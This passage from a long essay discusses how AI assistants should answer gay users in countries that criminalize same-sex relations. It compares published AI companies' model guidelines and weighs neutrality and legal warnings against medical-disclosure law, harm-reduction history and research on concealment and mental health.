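
A tacit understanding may be even more valuable where same-sex relations are a crime. A mother in Accra who has never been told that her son is gay has less to repeat to a neighbor, and arguably less to report if Ghana's bill becomes law, although that would depend on how the courts read the duty to report. But Decena's subjects lived in New York, where the law didn't threaten them and most could presumably have moved out. The arrangement also depends on the family's continued cooperation, which the man can't negotiate because nobody is supposed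 to mention it. For the same reason, he can't easily ask his family for help if a blackmailer threatens to tell everyone that he has a boyfriend.

Both works support letting the user choose his own goal, whether that is openness, a quiet understanding, or just getting through the holidays. Neither gives a reason for an assistant to stay silent about morality. An assistant could accept everything in Decena and still tell the son that there is nothing wrong with him.

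### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, published with the first version in 2024, listed "Comply with applicable laws" among the rules, and "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviors. The newest version, published on October 29, 2026, groups the guidance under five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models don't yet fully reflect the document. The rules therefore show what the company is aiming for, but a user in Dakar may get a response that doesn't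 follow them.

**Objectivity.** Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed style instructions but kept the requirement to approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not infer that they want one from its guess about what they would like to hear. In an example that thezvi reproduces, a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model is supposed to give him the arguments of both supporters and critics. By the same reasoning, the model should not treat a woman's mention of her girlfriend as a request to defend same-sex relationships, or a man's writing from Senegal as a request to condemn them. OpenAI's rule is thus closer to taking no side than to deferring to the majority.

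**Contested moral questions.** In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told its models to answer moral questions by describing the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It made exceptions for questions on which nearly everyone in the world would agree and for those involving fundamental human rights, giving slavery as an example. This wording has an odd result for a gay user. The model should tell him that imprisoning him is wrong, because that is a question of human rights, at least if one accepts the Human Rights Committee's reading of the covenant. But it should not say whether his relationship is immoral, because the world is plainly divided on that. If he asks whether he is ill, the model has no reason to hold back, because that is a factual question that medicine can answer.

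OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, and no user or developer can change the top ones, which it calls "root" rules. In October 2025 OpenAI described these as mostly prohibitions on things that could contribute to catastrophe, physically harm people, violate laws or undermine the ranking itself. According to thezvi, the new version puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws", which he considers a change for the worse.

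The description of the root rules doesn't distinguish laws against fraud from laws against same-sex relations. Suppose two men in Dakar ask how to share a flat without attracting attention. If the rule covers only the model's own actions, the model can help, because discussing a tenancy isn't a sexual act. If the rule also covers helping others break the law, the model might refuse. The narrower reading is more natural, but even under that reading the advice could be illegal in Senegal, where "supporting" LGBT people is now an offense in its own right and a hostile prosecutor could treat the advice as support. Much then depends on whether Senegalese law is "applicable" to a model that runs on servers abroad, which a lawyer could argue either way. OpenAI adds that the model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That is sensible for a model that might delete files,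 but it would leave two men who have already decided to move in together without advice that might have kept them safe.

**Human rights.** OpenAI places what it calls red-line principles above these instructions, and thezvi says it left them unchanged in the latest revision. In them, OpenAI promises that no one should ever use its models to facilitate persecution or mass surveillance. This would clearly forbid a police tool that searched chats for gay users. It is less clear how it applies to an ordinary conversation, because withholding advice from a persecuted man isn't the same as helping to persecute him. He gets more help from another principle, that people using ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. The risk of arrest surely qualifies, so ChatGPT would fall short of OpenAI's own standard if it explained the range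 of moral opinion on homosexuality but left out that risk.

**Changes made for local law.** OpenAI also commits to being open about significant changes in its models' behavior, including changes "due to local laws", especially where these affect fundamental rights. Localization may override only the weakest level of its rules, except where needed to comply with the law. So OpenAI shouldn't make ChatGPT less objective about homosexuality in Senegal because most Senegalese would like that, but it could do so if the law required it, provided it told people. Whether it would share the blame for the result is a separate moral question. The commitment doesn't specify a notice inside the conversation, and a man in Dakar who asks about his mother is unlikely to have read a policy page first. It also doesn't bind other companies that build products on OpenAI's models, though OpenAI encourages them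 to follow it.

**Social norms.** The October revision adds a default about following relevant social norms, which Newsroom America connects with care and with attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The effect of this default depends largely on how "relevant" is interpreted. Taking into account that two men who hold hands in Dakar will attract attention is a form of care. Expecting the model to share the disapproval behind that attention would bring back deference to the majority. The revision's emphasis on human agency favors taking the disapproval into account without sharing it.

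In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, summarized in its *Model Release Notes* (2026). When credible risks arise, the model should encourage the involvement of parents, guardians and other trusted adults or professionals. This is good advice for most dangers a sixteen-year-old might mention, but one in Dakar who is afraid that his father will find his messages is in danger from a parent, the first person on that list. The word "trusted" allows the model to suggest someone else, but it would have to detect the need to do so, and in Senegal a teacher or nurse may now be afraid to help.

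The public seems to like objectivity in principle. When OpenAI compared its rules with people's preferences, it found high agreement on objectivity and honesty. Disagreements clustered around subjects such as political and sexual content, and a question about a same-sex relationship in a criminalizing country usually involves both.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, calls its equivalent document a constitution. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve a divided public and mostly keep their opinions to themselves. It wants this reticence on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, it wants Claude to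 say so even if the answer is unwelcome. Anthropic also argues that if Claude nudged people toward its views, it could influence society far more than a single person doing the same.

Except on the law, a gay user in Dakar would probably get much the same treatment under Anthropic's guidance as under OpenAI's rule on objectivity, with a plain answer on whether homosexuality is an illness and a reserved one on whether it is a sin. Anthropic lists the rule of law and legitimate authority as one consideration for Claude to weigh against others, such as privacy, equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. Claude could therefore reasonably conclude that a statute against the user's relationship deserves little weight, which OpenAI's description of its root rules doesn't obviously permit. Anthropic also tells Claude to lean toward respecting someone's choice to do something legal that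 endangers only himself. A same-sex relationship in Dakar endangers mainly the two people in it, but it is illegal. The guidance doesn't settle whether the same respect applies, so Claude has to decide for itself and might well reach different answers in different conversations.

Google and Meta have published less about this question. Google's guidance for its Gemini app has favored presenting several perspectives on contested subjects unless the user asks for a particular one. Meta said when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 that it wanted them to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. These approaches suit a student writing an essay about gay marriage, but they are much less helpful when the contentious issue is the user's own sexuality or gender identity.

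### Neutrality about the person asking

The main objection to neutrality, which supporters of affirmation already rely on, is that balance suits someone watching a dispute, but the man in Dakar is asking about himself.

If a Jewish teenager in a violently antisemitic town asked an assistant whether Jews are as bad as everyone says, hardly anyone would want it to reply with a balanced summary of local opinion. If we accept such a summary for the gay teenager, we must have already decided that his question is open to reasonable disagreement in a way that the Jewish teenager's isn't. That may be defensible, but it is a moral judgment, and whoever wrote the assistant's rules made it in advance.

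Defenders of neutrality can reasonably reply that the comparison merges two questions. The first is whether the teenager is worth less than other people, ill, or deserving of violence. The second is whether sex between men is permissible. Serious religious traditions hold that it is not, while insisting that gay people have full human dignity. An assistant can answer no to every part of the first question and decline to settle the second. Many believers, including some who are gay, distinguish the two questions in this way.

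The reply works well for a user who asks about doctrine. If a man wants to know whether Islam permits his relationship, an assistant would overstep by giving a verdict, while describing what scholars have argued would treat him as an adult. The reply works less well for someone who doesn't experience his orientation and his conduct as separable. If he is told that he has full dignity but that the love he has organized his life around is an open question, this may strike him as a politer version of what he hears at home. The case for moral silence is therefore stronger when a user asks a moral or religious question than when he asks about himself, and an assistant that wants to be neutral has to be able to tell which he is asking.

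Whatever one decides about that, silence on morality doesn't require silence on anything else. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes no side in a war, and it does so in order to reach the wounded on both sides. An assistant could treat moral neutrality in the same way. Suppose the two men who want to share a flat live in Accra. It might tell them:

> The present law is rarely enforced, but parliament is working on a bill with prison terms for same-sex relations and a duty to report people. Friends often share a flat to save on rent, so I'd keep your explanation simple and make sure you both give the same one. I'd also think about who else will have a key, and where each of you could go if the landlord told you to leave.

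This answer does not depend on whether the men are doing wrong, and a devout Catholic and a gay activist could both have written it. It is also more useful than a warm message about love that does not mention the bill.

The Red Cross is also the standard cautionary example of neutrality. In 1942 its leaders considered a public appeal that would have touched on the deportation of civilians, but they decided against it and kept quiet about what they knew of the Holocaust. The organization has since called that silence a failure. An AI assistant faces a smaller but similar risk. A model that has learned to avoid the moral side of a subject can easily start avoiding the whole subject, and then the user gets neither a moral judgment nor the advice about the key.

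Moral questions can also get in the way of practical help. A man who is being blackmailed may write that he won't ask anyone for help because he brought it on himself. The assistant can tell him that extortion is the blackmailer's crime and that paying once often leads to further demands, without taking a moral position on sex. If he answers that he deserves it because of what he is, practical advice alone probably won't persuade him to seek help.

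## The case for warning of legal danger

People who want an assistant to warn its users care more about who is harmed if its advice turns out badly than about what it says on the morality of same-sex relations. Suppose a man in Dakar asks for help with a message to someone he has found on a dating app, goes to meet him, and is taken to a police station. He may lose his job, his family and his freedom, while the assistant that helped with the message loses nothing. Even a reckless friend who gave the same help would have had some reason for caution, because prosecutors in Senegal might charge the friend too.

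Much of the man's loss is permanent. Even if a court releases him, his neighbors will still know why he was there. aidsmap's *Globally, 1 in 12 MSM have been arrested for same-sex behaviour* describes a survey in which men with an arrest or conviction had poorer access to medical care than other respondents. Among men with HIV, those with an arrest or conviction had about half the odds of having access to treatment. The survey can't show that the arrests caused this, because poverty could make a man both easier to arrest and less able to see a doctor.

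Supporters of warning also argue that a man who goes to a meeting consents to the risk only if he knows how people get caught. If he doesn't know, he hasn't accepted the risk, even though nobody forced him to go. An assistant that keeps quiet to respect his choice therefore leaves him less able to choose.

### What doctors and lawyers must disclose

The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in medicine in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and her obstetrician hadn't told her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. This happened, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The obstetrician explained that she didn't usually mention the risk because women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean. The court held that doctors must disclose any "material" risk. A risk is material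 if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

A material risk can be very small. In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia found a surgeon negligent for not warning a woman that an operation on her bad eye carried a risk of about 1 in 14,000 of blinding her good one. She had questioned him persistently about complications, and the operation left her almost completely blind. By that standard, an assistant couldn't leave out the risk of prison just because most people who use dating apps in Accra never come to the attention of the police.

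Lawyers have a comparable duty. José Padilla, who had lived legally in the United States for some 40 years, pleaded guilty to a drug charge after his lawyer told him not to worry about deportation. The advice was wrong, and in *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010) the US Supreme Court held that defense lawyers must warn clients when a guilty plea may lead to deportation. The lawyer must state the consequence correctly if the law is clear, but need only say that there may be a risk if it is unclear. An assistant could apply the same rule to Senegal's amendment by stating the ten-year maximum definitely and saying that nobody yet knows what "supporting" a gay person covers.

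The comparison with a surgeon is imperfect because a surgeon proposes and performs the operation, whereas the assistant usually didn't suggest the meeting. The assistant also has only a few typed sentences to go on, while a surgeon has examined the patient. The duty to warn therefore seems strongest when the assistant recommends or helps with something risky, such as writing a dating profile, and weaker when a user mentions his boyfriend while asking for a recipe.

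Lawyers and doctors also differ in what they may do after the warning. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may explain the legal consequences of any plan but may not help a client carry out a crime. A doctor who has warned a patient about heroin can still treat him and tell him how to avoid an overdose.

### Warning to deter and warning to help

People who agree that the assistant should mention the danger can still disagree about what the warning is for. A deterring warning aims to stop the user. If the man in Dakar asks what to write to his match, it might read, "Same-sex relations are illegal in Senegal and you could go to prison. I strongly advise you not to meet him." A helping warning gives the risk, then ways to lower it, and leaves the decision to him:

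> People in Senegal have been arrested after the police found them through someone else's phone, and a stranger from an app could be a blackmailer. If you want to meet him, I can help you check who he is and plan a safer evening. If you'd rather wait, I can help you write a message telling him that.

There are good reasons for an assistant to discourage a user from meeting a stranger. Staying home removes the risk of that meeting, while precautions only lower it. The assistant can't tell whether the user follows its precautions or whether they work in his city, and a confident list of tips may encourage someone to go who would otherwise have stayed home. If the stranger has already asked for nude photographs and wants to meet at night on an empty building site, the assistant should tell the user not to go, as a sensible friend would, rather than offer a list of options.

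A warning meant to deter makes sense for one dangerous meeting, but it is much less convincing as advice for a whole life. A man of 22 who avoids every such meeting would have to keep avoiding them at 40 and at 60 unless the law changed. Years without a partner are also an irreversible harm, and he alone bears it. Many people will ignore the warning and go unprepared, and they may not come back to the assistant afterwards because they know what it will tell them.

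A warning meant to help can still be blunt. The assistant can tell a man that his planned meeting with a stranger looks like a trap and that he should cancel it. But its help doesn't depend on his agreeing. If he goes and the stranger demands money, he can still ask the assistant what to do.

### Where harm reduction comes from

A warning meant to help the user borrows from harm reduction, an approach that began with drug use. Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?* defines it as an effort to minimize the health, social and legal damage from drug use and drug laws. Practitioners don't judge people or require them to stop using drugs before getting help. Under this definition, the law itself can be a source of harm, and the organization includes legal and paralegal services among harm reduction methods, along with clean needles.

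*Accelerating harm reduction interventions to confront the HIV epidemic* traces harm reduction to Britain in 1926, when Sir Humphrey Rolleston, president of the Royal College of Physicians, proposed treating opium addicts with morphine or heroin. Amsterdam started one of the first needle exchanges in 1984, during a hepatitis B outbreak and under pressure from a "Junkies' Union" of drug users. According to Des Jarlais (2017), in *Harm reduction in the USA*, a large pharmacy in the city center had stopped selling syringes to drug users. When HIV tests became available, over 30% of the people who injected drugs and were tested in Amsterdam had the virus, and the city rapidly expanded the exchange.

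*Are we anywhere near there yet?* (Drucker and Crofts, 2017) calls AIDS the principal reason harm reduction emerged. Gay men's experience of the epidemic played some part in this. According to Wellcome Collection, health officials from Merseyside in northwest England met Glen Margo, who had promoted AIDS awareness among gay men in San Francisco, in 1985. When they asked what he wished his city had done in 1980, he answered "needle exchange," and they invited him to Liverpool to teach.

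Opponents objected that handing out needles would encourage drug use, much as critics of the helping warning fear that advice on safer meetings will encourage meetings. This fear held up exchanges in the United States for years. Des Jarlais writes that from 1988 Congress barred federal money for needle exchange until the health secretary found it "safe and effective," while the government refused to fund the research that could have shown this. Private foundations paid for early studies instead. In Tacoma, Washington, people who used the exchange had fewer new hepatitis B infections than those who didn't. In New Haven, Connecticut, the proportion of returned syringes containing HIV antibodies fell over time, which suggested that people were sharing syringes less. The secretary made the finding in 1998, but opposition in Congress kept the ban in place.

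An HIV outbreak in Scott County, Indiana, later showed the risk of having no needle exchange. In 2015, when the state still outlawed exchanges, 181 people in the county of fewer than 24,000 became infected. Indiana then legalized exchanges. Des Jarlais considers the evidence that they can minimize HIV transmission unequivocal. Harm Reduction International answers the charge that exchanges encourage drug use by saying that some people will use drugs whatever anyone tells them.

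### Harm reduction under laws against same-sex relations

The same approach is common in sexual health, and IAPAC's *What is harm reduction?* explicitly extends it to unsafe sex. But the comparison with drugs can be misleading, because heroin can kill a user even where it is legal, while two men having dinner in Dakar are in danger mainly from other people. The harms to be reduced are therefore arrest, blackmail and violence. Advice that treated the relationship as a kind of addiction would be insulting and inaccurate.

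Health workers have practiced harm reduction with men who have sex with men for decades in countries that criminalize sex between men. *Challenges in Providing Counselling to MSM in Highly Stigmatized Contexts* found that the counselors and other staff it studied in coastal Kenya, at least 13 people, saw no conflict between the law and their work. One nurse compared this work with her antenatal clinic, where she doesn't ask a pregnant woman, "How did you get the pregnancy? Is it legal or not?"

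The work also came to include protecting people from the law's effects. In 2018 the International HIV/AIDS Alliance and LINKAGES, a US-funded HIV project, published a safety and security toolkit for HIV programs. AIDS Data Hub describes it as designed for hostile environments, such as places where the law criminalizes the people a program serves. FHI 360 (2024) has adapted it for the Middle East and North Africa with groups from Egypt, Tunisia, Lebanon and elsewhere. Chiaha reports in *How punitive laws have encouraged human rights violations and increased HIV/AIDS transmission* that after a new law in Nigeria, organizations stopped holding group meetings and met people one at a time. An assistant that answers one person in private fits that way of working fairly well.

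These helpers took risks that an assistant doesn't. In July 2001, police in Lucknow, India, raided the offices of two HIV organizations and accused the staff of running a gay sex racket and distributing "obscene" educational materials. Four staff members spent 47 days in jail (Windy City Times, 2006). A counselor who might go to jail for a leaflet has a strong reason to know what the local police are doing, but an assistant doesn't, and it may pass on a precaution that no longer works.

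Some evidence suggests that advice of this kind changes behavior. *Participants' accrual and delivery of HIV prevention interventions*, a systematic review of programs in sub-Saharan Africa, includes one that combined peer educators with a drop-in center. In that program, the share of men who consistently used condoms with paying clients rose from 35.9% to 50.2%. Kenyan men who received regular counseling on reducing risk also reported fewer partners and less unprotected sex. These are self-reports, and people tend to tell counselors what they think counselors want to hear.

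None of this shows that safety advice prevents arrests. The case for giving a warning along with help rests partly on an analogy with health work. A sterile syringe protects against HIV however many people know about it, but police and blackmailers can change their methods when they learn of a popular precaution. How well a precaution works depends on how people get caught.

### How small risks add up

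A risk of arrest that looks trivial for one meeting can be serious over several years. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose each meeting with a new man from a dating app carries a 0.5% chance of arrest. The chance of getting through 50 such meetings without an arrest is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, which leaves about a 22% chance of at least one arrest. In general, for a risk *p* per meeting and *n* meetings, the chance of at least one arrest is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

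| Risk per meeting | Number of meetings | Chance of at least one arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | about 22% |
| 0.25% | 50 | about 12% |
| 0.5% | 25 | about 12% |
| 0.25% | 100 | about 22% |

Halving the risk of each meeting nearly halves the man's total risk, as much as going on half as many dates would. A precaution that lowers the risk of one date by only a quarter of a percentage point can therefore be worth a lot if he makes it a habit. This is the best argument for recommending precautions as well as warning of the danger, at least if the precautions work.

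The last row represents the concern that help encourages risk-taking. If the man feels safer and goes on twice as many dates, his total risk returns to its original level. But he has had 50 more meetings for the same total risk, and he may reasonably prefer that.

The calculation assumes that every meeting carries the same risk and that one meeting doesn't affect the next, and neither is likely to be true. A second date with a man who behaved decently on the first is probably safer than a date with a stranger, while a police campaign can make every meeting in a city more dangerous at once. Risk also differs between people. If half of a group faced a 1% risk per meeting and the other half none, the average would still be 0.5%, but over 50 meetings each person in the first half would have about a 40% chance of arrest and those in the second half none, so the 22% figure would be wrong for everyone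 in the group. An assistant can still tell a user that a small risk grows if he takes it often.

### When fear keeps people from care

A warning can also do harm, because a man who becomes afraid of the police may avoid the doctor too. The best evidence comes from Nigeria, where a new law in January 2014 increased the penalties around same-sex relationships and banned gay clubs and organizations. Schwartz and colleagues (*The Lancet HIV*, 2015) were already running an HIV study among men who have sex with men in Abuja, so they could compare visits before and after the law.

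According to the Guttmacher Institute, the study enrolled 707 men and questioned them at their first visit and at quarterly follow-ups, though only 404 came back. Men reported having ever been afraid to seek health care at 25% of visits before the law and 38% after it, and having avoided care at 20% and 28%. Because the men who enrolled later differed somewhat from the earlier ones, the researchers also looked for new reports among men who hadn't reported a given problem at first. After adjusting for differences such as age and education, they found that new reports of fear were 2.9 times as frequent after the law.

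In that follow-up analysis, however, neither new reports of avoiding care nor the dropout rate clearly increased. So the study provides stronger evidence that the law frightened men than that it kept them away from care. It may well understate how many stayed away, because men who had stopped going to clinics would not have filled in the questionnaire.

Researchers have since found similar signs in Uganda after its 2023 Anti-Homosexuality Act. *A descriptive analysis of rapid response social and legal support activities* (Melillo, Kasozi and colleagues, 2024) reports that use of HIV services fell by up to 60% at 84 drop-in centers, which serve groups at high risk of HIV. *Impact of the Anti‐Homosexuality Act on HIV service delivery in Uganda* (Nsubuga, Mugisha and colleagues, 2025) analyzes surveys from 320 public health facilities and 50 drop-in centers between 2022 and 2024. The odds that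 a client was a man who has sex with men fell by 37% at the facilities and 56% at the centers.

The first of those two figures is shaky. Interviewers at public facilities couldn't safely ask about sexuality, so the researchers counted any man who said he was familiar with lubricants. After such a law, some men would presumably deny being familiar with them. Interviewers at the centers asked about sexuality directly, but a frightened man might lie there too. The seven center managers the researchers interviewed gave more direct evidence. They described clients who had disappeared from treatment and several who had died. One manager recalled that people who needed a clinic "said, ah, let me die," because they thought someone there might report them.

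These studies measured the effects of laws and the publicity around them, so they don't show that a warning from an assistant would have the same effect. A user who has heard politicians on the radio every day may not become more afraid because a chatbot mentions prison. But the studies are evidence against vague, alarming warnings. The Ugandan manager said people were afraid partly because they didn't understand particular clauses of the act. Uganda's health ministry told public facilities in June 2023 to treat everyone without discrimination, and in April 2024 the Constitutional Court struck down the duty to report. A user who knew this might have gone back for his medicine.

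The main reply to the objection about fear is that a specific warning can also tell people what they don't need to be afraid of. But it must not understate the risks. Half of the men who have sex with men in the Ugandan survey had met with stigma at a public facility in the previous six months, and 8% said that staff had revealed their status to someone outside. Telling such men that clinics are perfectly safe would be false, and in Senegal, where patients have been missing HIV appointments since the arrests, it could also be harmful. It would be more useful to help the user find a clinic that other gay men trust.

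Practical help may also bring people back to clinics. Vasireddy, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Sustaining HIV service delivery to key population clients using client‐centered models*, followed three Ugandan drop-in centers run by one agency. Visits fell steeply between January and April 2023, while the bill was still under debate. The program then added telephone counseling, home delivery of medicine, better security and paralegals who explained people's rights. Visits returned to roughly their earlier level and stayed there until the count ended in November. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, the researchers had ties to the US program that paid for the changes, and other centers didn't recover in the same way. Few clients accepted the program's offer to have nurses draw blood outside the clinic, because they didn't want to reveal where they lived or worked.

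Medical law makes a narrow allowance for fear. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor may withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not merely to prevent what the doctor considers a bad choice. Similarly, the Nigerian and Ugandan findings are a reason to word a warning carefully and explain how to reach a doctor, but they don't justify leaving a man ignorant of how his neighbors got arrested.

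### Warnings that patronize or replace help

A chatbot patronizes a gay woman who has lived in Kampala for 30 years if, every time she mentions her girlfriend, it tells her that homosexuality is illegal. The repeated warnings also remind her that the state regards her as a criminal, and supporters of affirmation would count those reminders as a source of minority stress.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) helps separate warning from paternalism. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if falling is only a danger and not a certainty, we should just warn him, since only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Telling someone a fact he may not know respects his judgment, while refusing to help him until he gives up his plan is closer to restraining him.

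Mill's answer doesn't apply to the woman in Kampala, who has known about the legal danger all her life. The assistant would have to tell her something she may not know, such as a recent change in how the police find people, or else answer her question.

Warnings can also take the place of help. "Homosexuality is illegal in your country. Please consult a local lawyer" is true and takes no effort, and it lets the developer say the user was warned if he comes to harm. But it is close to useless to a man in Dakar, where lawyers are afraid to take such cases. The judges in *Montgomery* said similarly that doctors don't fulfill their duty by overwhelming a patient with technical information or routinely getting her signature on a consent form.

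Supporters of the helping warning can fully accept this criticism, because it is why they want to include precautions. It is a stronger objection to the deterring warning. Without the sentence about prison, the deterring answer would offer nothing to a user who has already decided to go, while the helping answer would still give him a way to check who the stranger is.

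## Whether coming out helps or harms where the law is hostile

Those who favor affirming users and those who favor warning them would disagree less if they knew what happens to people after they come out. If disclosure improves people's health even under hostile laws, an assistant that dwells on arrest may talk users out of something good for them. But warmly encouraging openness is dangerous if disclosure mostly leads to eviction, blackmail or a police report. Researchers have studied the question for decades, though mainly in countries where people are not imprisoned for being gay.

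### The average effect is small

In 2020 John Pachankis, a psychologist at Yale, and several colleagues published a meta-analysis of 193 studies of concealment and mental health. People who concealed their orientation more had slightly more depression, anxiety and similar problems. The correlation was about 0.13, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Concealment is therefore associated with less than 2% of the differences in mental health, so you can tell very little about how someone is doing from whether they hide their orientation.

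Results also varied a good deal around the average. The link was stronger in studies that measured concealment as a lack of open behavior, in recent studies and in younger samples, and weaker in samples made up only of bisexual people. *Minority Stressors, Rumination, and Psychological Distress in Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Individuals* lists studies that associated openness with more distress, others that associated it with less, and some that found no clear link.

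Suppes, van der Toorn and Begeny (2021), in *Unhealthy closets, discriminatory dwellings*, offer the plausible explanation that openness has both benefits and harms. They analyzed a 2010 survey of 3,594 LGBTQ people in the United States. Those who were more open felt closer to other LGBTQ people, and that closeness was associated with greater well-being. But they also perceived more discrimination, which was associated with lower well-being, so the net benefit was small.

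Both the benefits and the harms could be different in Dakar. A man there has few groups to join, and the discrimination he faces may include arrest. An assistant therefore can't rely on the American result to tell him that the benefits will outweigh the harms.

Most of these studies recruit through gay organizations, websites and social events, so they miss many people who hide their sexuality. *The mental health of sexual minority adults* (2015) instead used a survey of California's general population, and another study took a similar approach. In both, concealment was associated with fewer mental health problems, at least for some groups. Two studies are too few to overturn the findings of 193, but they suggest that the usual result depends partly on whom researchers reach.

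### Hiding is different from not telling

Jackson (2014), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin?*, a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, argues that concealing one's orientation and disclosing it are separate behaviors. Many researchers have treated them as opposites, so that anyone who hasn't come out counts as hiding. A bisexual woman married to a man may never mention her orientation and make no effort to hide it, because nobody asks. A gay man in a restaurant may tell a new friend he is gay while concealing it from others, by lowering his voice and checking the nearby tables for people he knows.

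Jackson tested the distinction between disclosure and concealment on 298 lesbian, gay and bisexual students. The two measures had a correlation of −0.47, so students who disclosed more tended to conceal less, but many didn't fit the pattern. Students who concealed more were more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, even when Jackson compared students with the same level of disclosure. Among students who concealed equally, those who had disclosed more were not clearly happier or less depressed, but they felt more attached to the LGB community and had somewhat less shame.

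Jackson and Jonathan Mohr, who supervised the thesis, later published an article on the same distinction. *Minority Stress and Loneliness in a Global Sample of Sexual Minority Adults* also measures concealment separately, by asking how often people change their mannerisms or avoid certain topics. It uses that measure rather than one of disclosure because earlier studies had tied concealment more closely to distress.

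If the effort of hiding does more damage than not having come out, a user may be able to feel better without telling anyone. Suppose a man in Accra has invented a girlfriend to satisfy his aunts and has to remember her job, her village and why she never visits. An assistant could help him replace this story with "I'm not thinking about marriage until I've saved some money," which is easier to keep up and may be true.

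The evidence that hiding is worse than simply not being open is mixed, though. The 2020 meta-analysis found a stronger link in studies that measured a lack of open behavior, which, if anything, suggests the opposite. Jackson recruited through student LGB organizations, and most participants were fairly open and well adjusted. They could usually stop hiding without much danger, whereas two men who share a flat in Dakar may need their cover story however tiring it is. Depression could also make people hide more, rather than hiding making them depressed.

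### Twenty-eight European countries

The largest body of evidence comparing more and less hostile surroundings comes from Europe. In 2012 the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights ran an online survey in 28 countries, recruiting people through more than 400 LGBT websites and social media. *How many sexual minorities are hidden?* (Pachankis and Bränström, 2019) reports that respondents were asked whether they were out to none, a few, most or all of their relatives, friends, neighbors, colleagues or schoolmates, and medical staff.

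The same two researchers had used these answers in 2018 to study life satisfaction. They had complete data for 85,582 lesbian, gay and bisexual people, and they scored each country for structural stigma, meaning a society's laws, policies and prevailing attitudes that disadvantage a group. Structural stigma accounted for 60% of the differences between countries in average life satisfaction and more than 70% of the differences in concealment. These figures describe national averages and can't be used to predict how satisfied a particular person will be.

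Pachankis and Bränström then asked how hostile laws and attitudes might make people less satisfied. Their analysis found two paths that ran in opposite directions:

- In more hostile countries people were less open, and people who were less open were less satisfied with their lives.
- People who were less open also suffered less discrimination and violence, which spared them some of the dissatisfaction that such treatment brings. This protection mattered most in the most hostile countries.

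Supporters of affirmation can cite this study's first path as evidence that the closet makes people unhappy, while supporters of warning can cite the second as evidence that it keeps them from something worse. The researchers accept both paths, and they ultimately blame the unhappiness on the stigma that makes people hide. A user who came out at an assistant's urging would no longer be hiding but would still face that stigma.

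However, the survey measured how open people were, not how much effort they put into hiding. A woman who had never mentioned her girlfriend to her neighbors got the same score as one who lied to them every day. The study therefore can't separate the harm of lying from any harm of keeping quiet.

Other European studies suggest that openness is more dangerous in hostile places. *Country-Level Structural Stigma, School-Based and Adulthood Victimization, and Life Satisfaction* asked 55,263 adults about their school years. People in higher-stigma countries reported more bullying if they had been open at school. Teenagers are a particular worry because they can't easily change schools or leave home.

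The benefits may also be greater in hostile places. *Stronger together* examined depression among people who took part in LGBTQ community life in 28 European countries. Participation was linked to more disclosure, and disclosure to less depression. Participation was also linked to more victimization, and victimization to more depression. The table gives the estimates for men, with negative numbers meaning less depression.

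| How participation is linked to depression | Higher-stigma countries | Lower-stigma countries |
|---|---|---|
| Through disclosure | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| Through victimization | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| The two together | −0.15 | −0.12 |

On these figures, men in the more hostile countries had more to gain from community life than men elsewhere, and the gain outweighed the added risk. This is the best evidence against a blanket warning to stay hidden. But it concerns disclosure that accompanies community life, where a man is likely to find people who accept him, and doesn't cover telling a disapproving father. It also comes from Europe, where even the higher-stigma countries didn't imprison men for joining a gay group.

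According to *Country-level structural stigma, identity concealment, and day-to-day discrimination*, transgender people in more hostile European countries were also less satisfied with their lives, and their greater concealment statistically accounted for this. An assistant should be careful about applying these findings to a transgender woman who can't conceal her identity, or who can conceal it only by living as a man, because she may not have the choice that these studies describe.

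### People who moved

Countries differ in wealth, health care and much else, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of hostile surroundings by comparing them. Researchers can also study people who move. *Structural Stigma and Sexual Minority Men's Depression and Suicidality* (Pachankis, Hatzenbuehler and colleagues, 2021) used a survey of 123,428 men in 48 European and nearby countries in 2017 and 2018. Of these men, 11,831 had moved to a country with less structural stigma than the one they were born in.

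Men from more hostile countries were more depressed than other migrants, but only if they had arrived within the past four years. Among men who had lived in the new country for five years or more, the hostility of their birthplace was not significantly linked to depression or suicidal thoughts. These men were also more open, less ashamed and less isolated than recent arrivals. This suggests that much of the harm fades after people leave.

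The men had changed their surroundings as well as their openness, and openness seems to have mattered less. When the researchers estimated how a hostile birthplace led to depression, the path through concealment had a size of 0.03, compared with 0.07 for social isolation and 0.08 for internalized stigma. In the main analysis, concealment among men who had never moved was significantly linked with suicidal thoughts but not with depression. When the researchers left out factors such as education and employment, it was significantly linked with depression but not with suicidal thoughts, so neither result is very secure.

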